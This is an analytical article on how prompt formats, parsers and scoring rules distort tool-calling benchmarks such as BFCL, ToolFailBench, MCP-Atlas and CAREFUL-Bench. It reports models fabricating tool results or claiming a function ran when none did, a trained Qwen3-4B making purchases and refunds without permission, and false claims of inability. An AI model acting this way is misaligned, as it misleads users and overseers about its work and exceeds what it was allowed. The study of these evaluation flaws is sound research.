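Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% on reasoning tasks in free prose, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it, so most of the loss came from asking for the format. If a reply did not parse, they searched it for the answer by other means. For competition mathematics they used a language model as judge, because automatic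 extraction kept missing correct answers inside markup, which made the loss look larger.

Letting the models answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholder sentences instead of doing the calculation.

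Nguyen and colleagues also found that asking for a format did more harm than enforcing it. Under constrained decoding, Llama 3 8B solved 2% of last-letter problems when it had to reason inside a JSON object and 71% when it reasoned in prose first. In the second condition, constraints started only after a trigger token, a method taken from an overlapping team's earlier paper, *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026). So Tam and colleagues were right that a required format can harm reasoning, and Kurt was right that blocking invalid tokens is not the main cause.

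Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where the format encodes part of what makes an answer correct. Two papers give direct evidence on tool choice. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) reports an 18.4-point gain in accuracy across ten models when plain text replaced JSON calls. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) repeats the test with 14 models, which wrote YES or NO next to each tool's name. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 47.4% for structured calls.

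Two models account for 627 of the 755 structured trials that ended in an error, and one of them had no native support for tools. The other twelve models gained about 8.5 points on average. The tools took no arguments, so the test covers choosing a tool but not filling in its arguments. The YES/NO list also makes the model consider every tool in turn, which may help regardless of format.

The format affected individual models very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61.9% with the list and 18.8% with structured calls, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.3% with the list and 82.1% with structured calls, though its results cover only six of the eight test conditions. An evaluator comparing the two would pick a different winner depending on the format.

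## Answers given in place of a function call

No parser can recover a call that the model did not write. A model with a suitable tool may still do the calculation itself, describe what it is about to do, or report a result that no tool produced.

### Four replies under three scoring rules

Call matching, BFCL's usual method for single-turn items, scores only the parsed call. Final-answer checking runs any tools the model calls, then checks what the model tells the user, regardless of how it reached that answer. A combined rule requires both the right call and a final answer that agrees with the tool's result. The table applies these three rules to four invented replies to the dice question.

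| Reply | Specimen | Call matching | Final-answer checking | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direct answer | "The chance is about 0.13%." | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Wrong direct answer | "The chance is about 7.5%." | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Plan without a call | "I'll use the binomial function with 20 trials and 5 successes." | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Invented tool result | "The binomial function returned 0.00129, so the chance is about 0.13%." | Fail | Pass | Fail |

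The wrong answer, 7.5%, is the chance of exactly fifteen sixes, which a model gets if it swaps the probabilities of success and failure. Calling the function would probably have prevented this mistake. Call matching scores both this answer and the correct one as zero.

The reply with the invented result is the most misleading, because the user will think software did the calculation. Final-answer checking passes it because the number is correct. The evaluator has to compare the reply with the record of executed calls to detect the false claim that a function ran.

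The plan may only be unfinished, like those GPT-4o wrote on Live API-Bench, but a single-turn item ends before the call can follow.

Call matching has a flaw too, since it passes a model that makes the right call but would then have misreported the result. Only the other two rules catch that error.

### Necessary and optional tools

A model must call a tool if the answer depends on private or current data, such as a customer's balance or today's exchange rate, or if the user wants an action, such as cancelling an order. Without a call, it can't succeed at either task. Any balance it states is made up, and an order it says it has cancelled still stands. An evaluator who checks only the text could pass that false report, so evaluating an action requires checking its result, in this case whether the order was cancelled.

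The dice question contains all the necessary information, so a model that has learned the formula can work out the answer without the tool. The item's record in the Inspect Evals documentation includes no instruction to use the function. Unless the evaluator adds one, the model gets no indication that a correct answer will fail if it is given without a function call.

The user asked for a probability and got the right one. The score of zero shows only that the model did not call the function, which it may well have been able to do. A developer may still want the call, because models make arithmetic mistakes, one correct answer may be luck, and it may matter that every figure comes from software somebody can check.

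How often models can manage without a tool depends on the task. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark with easy, medium and hard versions of each type of task. An easy combinatorics question asks for the number of ways to choose 2 items from 5, and a hard one asks the same for 25 items from 50. Without tools, six open models averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones.

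Whether a tool is necessary also depends on the model. On the easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.0% without tools and Qwen3-32B scored 82.8%. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore define necessity separately for each model. They had four small models answer 4,000 arithmetic questions ten times each without tools. If a model got a question right all ten times, they counted the tool as unnecessary for that model on that question. They then offered the models a calculator and recorded whether each model called it. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

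| Model | Questions answered without a call | Share of these that the model always got right without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,036 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,266 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,246 | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,874 | 46% |

A benchmark that required the calculator would count all these replies as failures. For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of them would be on questions the model reliably gets right, while for Llama-3.2-3B more than half would be on questions where it needed help. A question counts as needing the calculator if the model makes even one mistake in ten tries, so some of the replies to those questions were probably correct too.

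A benchmark designer can avoid the problem by making the tool necessary for every model. When2Tool's hard factual questions, for example, are about invented treaties and games that exist only in the benchmark's own database. With arithmetic questions, larger numbers make a direct answer less likely to be correct, but a stronger model may still get it right without the tool.

### Plans that stop before the call

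Sun and colleagues also found an extreme case of models planning calls without making them. When they told the six models to first reason about whether they needed a tool, the four Qwen models continued to call tools, but the two Llama models almost stopped. Llama-3.3-70B made 4,377 calls on 2,250 tasks with the ordinary prompt and none with the reasoning step, even when the prompt also said that tool use was mandatory. According to the researchers, the Llama models said they intended to call tools but never produced a valid call.

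When2Tool checks final answers, so Llama-3.3-70B still scored 47.9% without making any calls, down from 83.1% with the ordinary prompt. A benchmark that matched calls would have scored the same replies 0%. When2Tool's score still depends on a parser, because the benchmark reads the final answer from a marked box and would miss a correct answer written elsewhere.

The count would also be exactly zero if the model wrote calls after its reasoning in a format that the software did not recognise. The model wrote calls that the software could read when given the ordinary prompt, but the reasoning step may have changed their format.

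### A benchmark of the choice itself

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests the choice between calling a tool, answering directly, asking a question and admitting that the available tools can't answer. Ross and colleagues started with human-written BFCL questions and used a language model to keep only those that need a tool, such as questions about live data or a database, so a direct answer is always wrong. This filter removes calculator questions, so it would have removed the dice question.

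The main version of the test needs no parser. For each question, the researchers used a language model to help write one reply of each of the four kinds. The software then calculates the probability the tested model assigns to each reply and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The table shows the choices of three older models on questions where a function call is the right response.

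| Model | Call | Direct answer | Question to the user | "Unable to answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,287 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,116 | 11 | 167 | 1 |
| xLAM 7B | 756 | 133 | 393 | 13 |

Call matching would score every response in the last three columns as zero. Counting them separately shows that when xLAM 7B, a small tool-calling model, fails to call a function, it asks an unneeded question about three times as often as it answers directly. A developer would correct these two errors in different ways.

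The method shows which ready-made reply a model favours, but the model may write something different on its own. Ross and colleagues therefore also let models reply freely and had GPT-4 Turbo sort the replies into the four categories. A model they had trained on similar examples scored 66.1 out of 100 this way, compared with 52.4 on the ready-made replies, apparently because it worded its own replies differently. The two methods gave similar results for models without that training.

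Even after filtering, a direct answer isn't always completely wrong. One question is a request for a forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park, and a model could correctly answer that the trees will grow a moderate amount. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption doesn't fit calculations, where a tool improves accuracy but takes time and computing power. They suggest that a benchmark covering such tasks should let users adjust the scoring to their priorities. For the dice question, that could mean reporting correct direct answers separately so readers can decide whether to count them.

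### Skipped tools in ToolFailBench

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses the combined rule. The benchmark has 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 that do not, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. To pass a task that requires a tool, a model must call the expected tool and use the result in its answer.

Many of the questions are about facts that a model might remember, such as a company's share price, so Soni made the tools return different values from the ones it would remember. For instance, if a model is likely to remember a price of about $180, the tool returns $247.83. An answer from memory is then wrong, and the finance prompt also forbids it. A missing call is therefore a much clearer error here than on the dice question.

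A fixed set of rules and two language-model judges label each reply, and the majority decides. A reply that fails a task requiring a tool gets one of three labels:

- "Tool-Skip" if the model made no valid call;
- "Result-Ignore" if it called the tool but did not use the result;
- "Output-Fabrication" if it called the tool and added invented data.

Tool-Skip rates across the 19 models on the leaderboard range from 11.8% for xAI's Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Tool-Skip is the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often ignored the result.

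These rates include direct answers, refusals, and calls that the model wrote as plain text and the system never executed, because the judges were told to count all three as skipped tools. The parser could have missed some of those plain-text calls.

The Tool-Skip label probably also covers calls to the wrong tool. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98.4% of the tasks that did not need one, but had a Tool-Skip rate of 20.6% on the tasks that did. A model that calls tools so readily seems unlikely to skip that many necessary calls. Both judges are instructed to choose Tool-Skip whenever the expected tool is missing from the executed calls, even if the model called another one. Each field has nine tools, some of them similar, so calls to the wrong tool could account for many of the skips.

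Two further models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no executed calls on the tasks that required them. Yet some of their answers gave a plausible value and named a tool as its source. Soni counts both these invented results and honest direct answers as skipped tools, although the invented results mislead the user more. The finance prompt may have encouraged the wording, because its sample answer begins "Per `get_quote`", which a model could copy without calling anything.

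Soni left both models off the leaderboard and treats Mistral-7B only as an illustration, because the parser may have contributed to its missing calls. If Soni had included it, it would have scored zero, and most readers would have blamed the model. Soni considers GLM-4-9B a cleaner example because the trace, the record of the run, itself shows no calls. But the trace lists only executed calls, so it would look the same if the model had written calls that the software failed to recognise. Soni also excluded a third model because a software mismatch had filled its output with unreadable text.

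### Final answers in MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) checks only the final answer. Its 1,000 tasks use 220 real tools, connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. Each task has a list of factual claims that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. A language-model judge gives each claim full, half or no credit, and the model passes if the average is at least 0.75. Models can therefore reach the answer in any way, including without tools.

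When a model fails, a judge reads its calls and its answer and chooses the main cause from eleven categories. One of these, "no tool use", means the model answered from its own knowledge without calling any tool. It accounts for 10.5% of all failures, but 40.1% of OpenAI o3 Pro's, 25.7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 22.9% of GPT-5.1's.

These percentages are shares of each model's failures, so they can't be compared directly between models with different pass rates. The share was 13.0% for GPT-5.5 and 7.9% for GLM-4.7, but GPT-5.5 failed far fewer tasks. As a share of all tasks, "no tool use" was the main cause of failure on about 3% for both models and about 22% for o3 Pro.

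Three models appear in both benchmarks. The last column of the table is calculated from the failure shares and the pass rates.

| Model | ToolFailBench: Tool-Skip, share of tasks requiring a tool | MCP-Atlas: no tool use, share of failures | MCP-Atlas: no tool use, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 25.7% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 6.2% | 2.7% |

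In ToolFailBench, the three models are less than five points apart. In MCP-Atlas, Haiku fails for lack of a call almost six times as often as the other two. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, since MCP-Atlas has separate categories for choosing the wrong tool and for stopping too early. Most of its tasks also need several calls, and a model that makes just one is not counted under "no tool use". A developer checking how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 skips a necessary tool could therefore find either 16% or 3%, depending on the benchmark.

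Bandi and colleagues diagnose only failures, so their figures don't show how often a model passed without calling a tool. Such passes were probably rare, because they wrote the tasks to depend on outside data, and nearly all the tasks need tools from at least two servers.

### Instructions and settings that force a call

An evaluator can also tell the model to use a tool. A direct answer then breaks an explicit instruction, so a score of zero is easier to justify. However, the score no longer measures whether the model would call the tool without being told to.

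The exact wording of the prompt can greatly affect scores. With Sun and colleagues' ordinary prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 93.7% and Qwen3-32B scored 94.1%. When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked the models to use them sparingly, the 14B model made fewer than half as many calls and dropped to 77.3%, while the 32B model scored 93.3%. An evaluator who used only the second prompt would conclude that the larger model is far better at these tasks.

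Some model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also have a setting that requires the model to call a function. This removes direct answers and plans from the results, so the evaluator can see whether the model chooses the right function and arguments. On the dice question, it would show whether a model that usually does the calculation itself can also write the call. But the setting prevents the model from declining when no tool fits, and if the user has left out a required value, the model has to invent one.

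Forcing a call can also hide how a model behaves when it has a choice. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities. Each model answered without web search, with compulsory search, and with optional search. The table shows four of the models, with scores from 0 to 1. The last column takes the better of the no-search and compulsory-search results for each request.

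| Model | No search | Compulsory search | Free choice | Requests searched under free choice | Better result for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |

When search is compulsory, Mistral scores 13 points higher than Llama. When the models can choose whether to search, they score level, because Llama always searches and Mistral never does. Mistral's search rate of exactly 0% is as suspect as the zero counts in the other studies, because software that failed to recognise its calls would also report 0%.

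Unnecessary calls can also do harm that doesn't show in the average. For GPT-5.5, compulsory search adds only one point, but taking the better of the results with and without search for each request adds nine. Search must therefore have helped with some requests and hurt with others. Some of the nine points could be due to chance, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and taking the better of two varying scores raises the average even if search makes no difference.

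Wu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B gave highly accurate answers without search on 150 of the 500 requests, and that compulsory search made 48 of those answers worse. Search improved 154 of the other 350. A benchmark that gives credit for every expected call would score the model the same whether search improved the answer or made it worse.

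## Refusals, clarifying questions and items where no call is right

Sometimes the right reply contains no function call. The available tools may not fit the request, the user may have left out a value the function needs, or the request may be harmful. If the model makes a call anyway and the parser misses it, the error isn't counted and the model's score is too high.

### Five replies that a parser reads alike

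The table shows five invented replies from a model whose only tool is `calc_binomial_probability`.

| Kind of reply | Specimen | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal on safety grounds | "I won't help you cheat the other players." | The request is harmful |
| Statement that no tool fits | "This function works out probabilities, so it can't look up your train." | The request needs a different tool |
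| Request for missing information | "How many times will you roll the die?" | The user left out a required value |
| Claim of inability | "I have no way to calculate probabilities." | Never, since the tool does exactly this |
| Broken call | `[calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6]` | Never |

The broken call lacks a closing parenthesis. A strict parser returns an empty list for all five replies, as it did for the unparsed replies to the dice question. Even reading the text may not be enough to tell them apart, because whether "I don't have a tool for that" is correct or a false claim of inability depends on the item's tool list.

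*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses "refusal" for replies such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that" when the model should have made a call. These replies have nothing to do with safety, so a "refusal rate" based on them would mostly measure unhelpfulness.

Native mode has the same problem. Wang and Sang (2026) point out in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* that the evaluator receives a successful response with an empty list of calls whether a call was lost or the model decided not to act.

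### BFCL's irrelevance rule

BFCL tests abstention with irrelevance items, which offer only functions that do not fit the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks about traffic laws in Texas and a model wrongly calls `lawsuit_search`. BFCL also has a few relevance items, where a function does fit and the model should call it.

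The copy of BFCL's code in Llama Stack scores irrelevance and relevance items with one true-or-false value for whether the reply contains a function call. The value starts as false and becomes true only if the parser decodes a call. An irrelevance item passes if the value is false, and a relevance item passes if it is true. According to a comment in the code, a decoding failure counts as no function call.

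The same broken reply can therefore fail one item and pass another. The call with the missing parenthesis fails on the dice question, but it would pass if the user had asked for a train time, even though the model tried to use a tool that cannot help. An empty reply, a reply cut off by the length limit, or an error message that the evaluator had stored as a reply would also pass on the train question.

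The rule is reasonable because a statement that no tool fits is not code, so it fails to decode just as a broken call does, and the scoring rule can't tell the two apart. If the code treated every such failure as wrong, it would fail nearly every model that declined in words. Even an empty list fails to decode in this copy of the code, which strips the brackets first and then has nothing left to parse.

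On relevance items, any decodable call passes. The code ignores the checker's result for the function and its arguments, so a model could call the wrong function and still get the point.

BFCL's own software follows the same irrelevance rule. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that version 4 counts any answer without a parseable call as a correct decline. One of the project's developers, HuanzhiMao, in *[BFCL] How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, warned on GitHub that weak models whose replies could not be decoded would score almost 100% on irrelevance.

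### What a parser that reads nothing would score

The post concerned the live set of version 2, which has 2,251 items contributed by users. Of these, 875 are irrelevance items and only 41 are relevance items. At the time, BFCL calculated overall accuracy on this set by giving every item equal weight. A parser that never found a call would pass all 875 irrelevance items and fail everything else, for a score of

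875 / 2,251 = 38.9%.

HuanzhiMao put the share at about half. It is actually 38.9%, which is still high for a system that cannot make a single call.

Such a parser can even beat a perfect one. Let w be the weight of the items where no call is right, and q the share of those items on which the model writes a call anyway. Let p be the share of the other items on which it writes a correct call. With a perfect parser, the score is

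(1 − w) × p + w × (1 − q).

With a parser that reads nothing, the score is w. This is the higher of the two whenever

w × q > (1 − w) × p.

Suppose a model writes a correct call on 30% of the items that need one and an unwanted call on 60% of the irrelevance items. On the version 2 live set, the model would score 33.9% with a perfect parser and 38.9% with one that extracts no calls, so repairing the broken parser would lower the score.

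Version 4 limits this effect by giving irrelevance a fixed weight. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, documentation for another evaluation package, the overall score is 40% agentic tasks (web search and memory), 30% multi-turn conversations, and 10% each for live calls, non-live calls and irrelevance. These weights match published leaderboard rows. For example, *BFCL* on LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists category scores for the model GLM-4.6 whose weighted average is exactly its overall score of 72.38.

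A parser that extracts no calls would therefore get 10 points out of 100 for irrelevance. With a perfect parser, the model in the example would get about 31 points if it was right on 30% of everything else, so repairing the parser would now raise its score. But EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists 1,124 irrelevance items and only 16 relevance items for version 4, and the relevance items do not count towards the overall score. An evaluator who pools the single-turn and multi-turn items without weights would still give about 25% to a parser that extracts no calls.

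Benchmarks without irrelevance items can also reward inaction. Wang and Sang ran a model on 115 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which checks the final state of a simulated shop. The server recognised none of the model's calls, but the model still solved seven tasks, presumably because the right outcome was to leave the shop's records unchanged.

### High irrelevance scores with low overall scores

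Small models often do much better on BFCL's irrelevance category than on the benchmark as a whole. The table uses leaderboard rows from December 2025, which the GitHub user monday8am copied into *BFCL Model comparison*. The last column is calculated with version 4's weights.

| Model | Overall | Non-live calls | Irrelevance | Share of overall score from irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.68 | 88.56 | 86.32 | 13% |
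| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.59 | 68.56 | 81.79 | 36% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.70 | 73.21 | 80.68 | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.85 | 37.90 | 53.03 | 49% |
| Gemma-3-1b | 6.82 | 2.23 | 58.28 | 85% |

Gemma-3-1b gets most of its points from items where it should make no call. A program that returned an empty reply to every question would beat it with 10 points. Gemma's score on the irrelevance items was 58.28, so its parser did work some of the time, finding unwanted calls on about 42% of them. The other 58% could be sensible abstentions, broken calls or unrelated text.

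This pattern is not limited to very small models. LLM Reference lists category scores for twelve leaderboard rows, and GPT-5 nano has the highest irrelevance score among them, 89.10, and the lowest scores on live and non-live calls. It may be good at recognising unsuitable tools, or it may simply call tools less often. It solved the quadratic equation by hand in an earlier test, which fits the second explanation.

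*Small agents should know what their tools do* reports clear cases of both real abstention and failed calls. The researchers ran BFCL version 4 on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and on several versions of Qwen3-4B that they had trained on different data.

| Model | Non-live calls | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, untrained | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, original training data | 31.4 | 95.8 |
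| Qwen3-4B, most refusals removed from the data | 84.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, with examples of unsuitable tools added | 86.7 | 89.6 |

Phi-4-mini got a perfect irrelevance score because BFCL's decoder found no call in any of the model's answers. Of these answers, 86% were prose, typically with the call written as a block of Python code. The rest were JSON without the required tags, or calls with a doubled opening tag. A more lenient decoder found calls in the same answers.

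The leaderboard rows from December 2025 give the same model 73.21 on non-live calls and 80.68 on irrelevance. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the parser extracted nothing in the run with the better irrelevance score.

Qwen3-4B scored 95.8 for a different reason. The public training data included many replies that no suitable tool was available, and Qwen learned to produce them too often. The paper's claim that it refuses nearly every prompt seems exaggerated, since it still scored 58.2 on live calls. When the researchers removed most of the no-tool replies from the data, the model called functions again, including on irrelevance items.

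The last row shows better judgment. The researchers added 1,500 examples in which the available tools are related to the request but cannot fulfil it. This restored the irrelevance score and slightly improved the score on non-live calls. Neither a broken parser nor a general reluctance to call tools can explain an improvement on both.

If only the irrelevance score is high, the evaluator needs to know how often the parser fails to read a call. Let f be that failure rate, measured on items that need a call, and let I be the irrelevance score as a fraction. If the parser fails equally often on both kinds of item, the share of irrelevance items on which the model really wrote a call is

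q = (1 − I) / (1 − f).

If a model scores 90% on irrelevance and the parser reads every call, the model wrote an unwanted call on 10% of items. If the parser misses half of all calls, the same score means the model wrote one on 20% of items. For Phi-4-mini, dividing the share of items marked wrong by the share of calls the parser reads gives zero divided by zero, so its score doesn't measure whether it can abstain.

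*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports enough data for a rough version of this check. Three models trained on different datasets wrote unwanted calls on 17, 11 and 6 of 240 irrelevance items. On 200 items that need several calls, between 0% and 2% of their outputs could not be parsed. Correcting for such a low rate barely changes the results, so nearly all of the models' abstentions on the irrelevance items appear to be real.

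### Clarifying questions in CAREFUL-Bench

A model that asks a question in BFCL's multi-turn conversations usually loses a point. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so nobody answers, and a turn without a call fails if the expected solution has one. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), a benchmark that adds new scoring rules to these conversations, examines how this affects cautious models. Of the 734 turns in the basic category, 322 require a destructive call, one that deletes data, contacts other people, moves money or has a similar effect. A model that asks for permission before making such a call fails the turn.

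Two other categories include turns where the model should not act, because a function or a required value is missing. A model can pass these turns by asking for information, but asking for permission earns no credit in any category.

#### Detecting a question

CAREFUL-Bench adds a scripted user that can answer the model's questions. Its software first applies the model's usual BFCL parser. If the parser finds no call, a detector removes tool-call blocks, code and web addresses from the reply and checks the remaining prose for a question. The reply counts as a question if any sentence ends with a question mark or contains an explicit request for confirmation, such as "please confirm" or "shall I proceed".

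The scripted user then answers yes or no, or repeats the original request, depending on what the model asked and which calls the expected solution contains. An earlier detector by the same researchers treated any sentence containing "should" as a question, including "the file should arrive shortly".

With this user, Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose by 4.4 points. The user answered at least once in 101 of Haiku's 800 conversations. Haiku passed 29 of those, compared with 11 of the same conversations under the standard rules. Haiku generated new replies for this run, so some of the change is random, but in conversations where the user never answered, the two runs differed no more than repeated runs of one model normally do.

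Other models asked questions without benefiting. Qwen3-8B, for example, received 122 answers to its questions and did not improve. The user said yes 38 times, but the model made the destructive call it had proposed in only 11 of those cases.

Nearly all the useful questions were requests for information. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, no model completed more than six with permission for every destructive call.

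#### Changing the detector

Kovalenko and Redchych also used three other detectors to re-score the stored replies from the standard runs. The table shows how many of Claude Haiku 5.5's turns each detector counted as questions.

| Detector | Turns counted as questions |
|---|---|
| Question marks and confirmation phrases, any sentence | 143 |
| Question marks only | 120 |
| Question marks, "shall", "should" or "would you like" | 186 |
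| Last sentence only | 16 |

A detector that checks only the last sentence misses most of Haiku's questions, because Haiku tends to ask and then add a closing remark. The choice of detector affects some models more than others. The detector that accepts "should" raised Falcon3-3B's count from 10 to 62, while none of the four detectors found any questions from Hammer2.1-7B. Evaluators who report how often models ask for clarification should publish the detection rule with the number.

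Even a good question detector cannot correct a parser's mistakes. The parser again found no readable calls from Phi-4-mini, and the detector counted 502 of the model's turns as questions. Some of those turns may contain a call written as code, followed by an offer of further help. In that case, the parser would miss the call, and the detector would delete the code and count the closing offer as a request for clarification.

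### Failed calls that look like safe behaviour

Some safety tests, such as AgentHarm, give a model tools and a harmful request, then check whether it complies. If such a test counts only the harmful calls that run, every broken call makes the model look safer. The table shows invented results for two models on 100 harmful requests.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 60 | 20 |
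| Harmful call runs | 40 | 10 |
| Model attempts a harmful call that the parser cannot read | 0 | 70 |
| Requests with no harmful call run | 60% | 90% |

Model B refused only a third as often as Model A, although it looks much safer in the last row. If a developer deployed Model B with a better parser, it could carry out 80 of the 100 requests.

CAREFUL-Bench has a real example of the same effect, although its tasks are harmless. It counts destructive calls that the user did not ask for. In the basic category, it recorded none for Phi-4-mini and between 17 and 173 for each of the other twelve models. By this count alone, Phi-4-mini would be the most careful model tested, but the software never recognised any of its calls. Kovalenko and Redchych avoid calling it careful by also requiring models to complete their tasks, and Phi-4-mini completed none.

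Safety training can produce broken calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes training models to avoid certain bad actions, such as deleting something without permission. In a first attempt, a mistake in the method also discouraged the models from writing the tag that closes a call. Two of the training methods left between 29% and 68% of tool-call blocks unclosed. The training curves looked normal, and the problem appeared only when the researchers ran the models on new tasks. In a test that counted executed deletions, this damage could have looked like better behaviour.

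A model with a high irrelevance score is not necessarily cautious. Among the Qwen3-4B versions that worked properly, the one trained on examples of unsuitable tools had the best irrelevance score. But on a set of online-shopping tasks, it made 64 purchases, cancellations or refunds without permission, compared with 24 for the version trained without those examples and 7 for the untrained model. It had learned to recognize unsuitable tools but had become less likely to ask before using suitable ones.

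A safety test should therefore report at least refusals, executed harmful calls and unreadable attempts separately. Other replies without a call are not necessarily refusals. A model that answers a request to steal money with "Which account should I transfer it to?" has not refused. A model that says it has no tool for the theft has not refused on safety grounds either, and might comply if it had one.

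## Parsers inside the model server

In native mode, the model server parses the output. It also builds the prompt, so it can affect both whether the model makes a call and whether the parser finds it.

### From request to structured call

Suppose an evaluator sends the dice question in native mode, with `calc_binomial_probability` in the request's `tools` field. The server first writes the function's definition into the prompt using the model's chat template, a small program that formats a conversation as in the model's training. The template also adds markers between messages and ends the prompt with a marker that opens the model's turn. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) explains that the model never receives the `tools` field itself.

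The model then generates its reply. Some models put a call between tags, and others use special tokens reserved for marking structure. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, writes one token to open a section for calls and another to open the call itself. It then writes an identifier such as `functions.calc_binomial_probability:0`, another token, and the arguments.

The server's parser looks for these markers, moves the function's name and arguments into a `tool_calls` field, and returns any other text as ordinary content. The `finish_reason` field shows whether the reply ended with a call. If the parser doesn't recognise a call, the evaluator may find it in the ordinary text or not at all.

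A call can go missing at every step.

| Step | Example | What the evaluator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the request | Ollama rejects any request with tools for Phi-3 | An error message |
| Writing the prompt | vLLM leaves out the marker that opens Kimi K2's turn | Mostly plain text |
| Generating the reply | A format constraint blocks the token that opens a call | An answer without a call |
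| Parsing the reply | vLLM's parser fails on an unexpected identifier | No call |
| Sending the response | A provider reports success but sends an empty body | An empty reply |

A better parser would help only in the fourth case, where the model has written a usable call. In the first three, the evaluator has to fix the setup and collect new replies.

The last example comes from *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models. Some failed requests returned HTTP 200, the standard code for success, with an empty body, and others returned the same code with an error message in the body. The researchers work for a service that routes requests between such companies, and they don't publish how many requests failed in each way.

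Empty replies can also arise before the parser runs. Zhou and colleagues traced such replies to the length limit or to a chat template that uses up the available tokens, and often saw them in small Qwen2.5 models with long system prompts.

### Requests that never reach the model

Tang and Zheng set out to measure how often small models write a valid function call, but found that their results depended partly on the server. They ran nine models on Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer. Ollama checks a fixed setting in each model's template before it accepts a request with tools. It rejected every such request for Microsoft's Phi-3 and two of Google's Gemma-3 models with the message "does not support tools".

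After its retries failed, the test software saved the sentence "Failed to get response after multiple retries." as if the model had written it, and didn't save the type of error. Anyone who analysed the saved conversations would have seen replies without a function call and scored these models 0%, although the models had never received the question.

Tang and Zheng then compared three set-ups on a task that needs several function calls:

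- native mode as it comes;
- native mode with a list of the tools and an example of the call format added to the prompt;
- prompt mode, with the same text but no `tools` field.

Each model attempted the task eight times in each set-up it could use. The score is the share of the model's turns that contained a valid call to an existing tool, averaged over the eight attempts. It doesn't measure whether the model chose the right tool.

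| Model | Native | Native with added text | Prompt mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0% | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 38% | 58% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 23% | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 82% | 44% |
| Phi-3-mini | Rejected | Not possible | 38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Rejected | Not possible | 100% |
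| Gemma-3-270m | Rejected | Not possible | 38% |

All three rejected models could write valid calls. However, Gemma-3-4B's score of 100% overstates its performance, because it excludes the half of turns in which the model failed to respond.

For the six models that Ollama accepted, the added text raised the score by 20 to 59 points. Tang and Zheng conclude that these models lacked clear instructions, not ability. The text also changed what the models wrote, so the gain doesn't show how many calls a parser had missed.

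The individual percentages are very uncertain. In prompt mode, the smallest Qwen model failed within two turns in seven of its eight attempts, and in the other it repeated valid calls for 41 turns. Its score is 34% averaged over attempts and 85% averaged over turns. The 34% has a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 59%.

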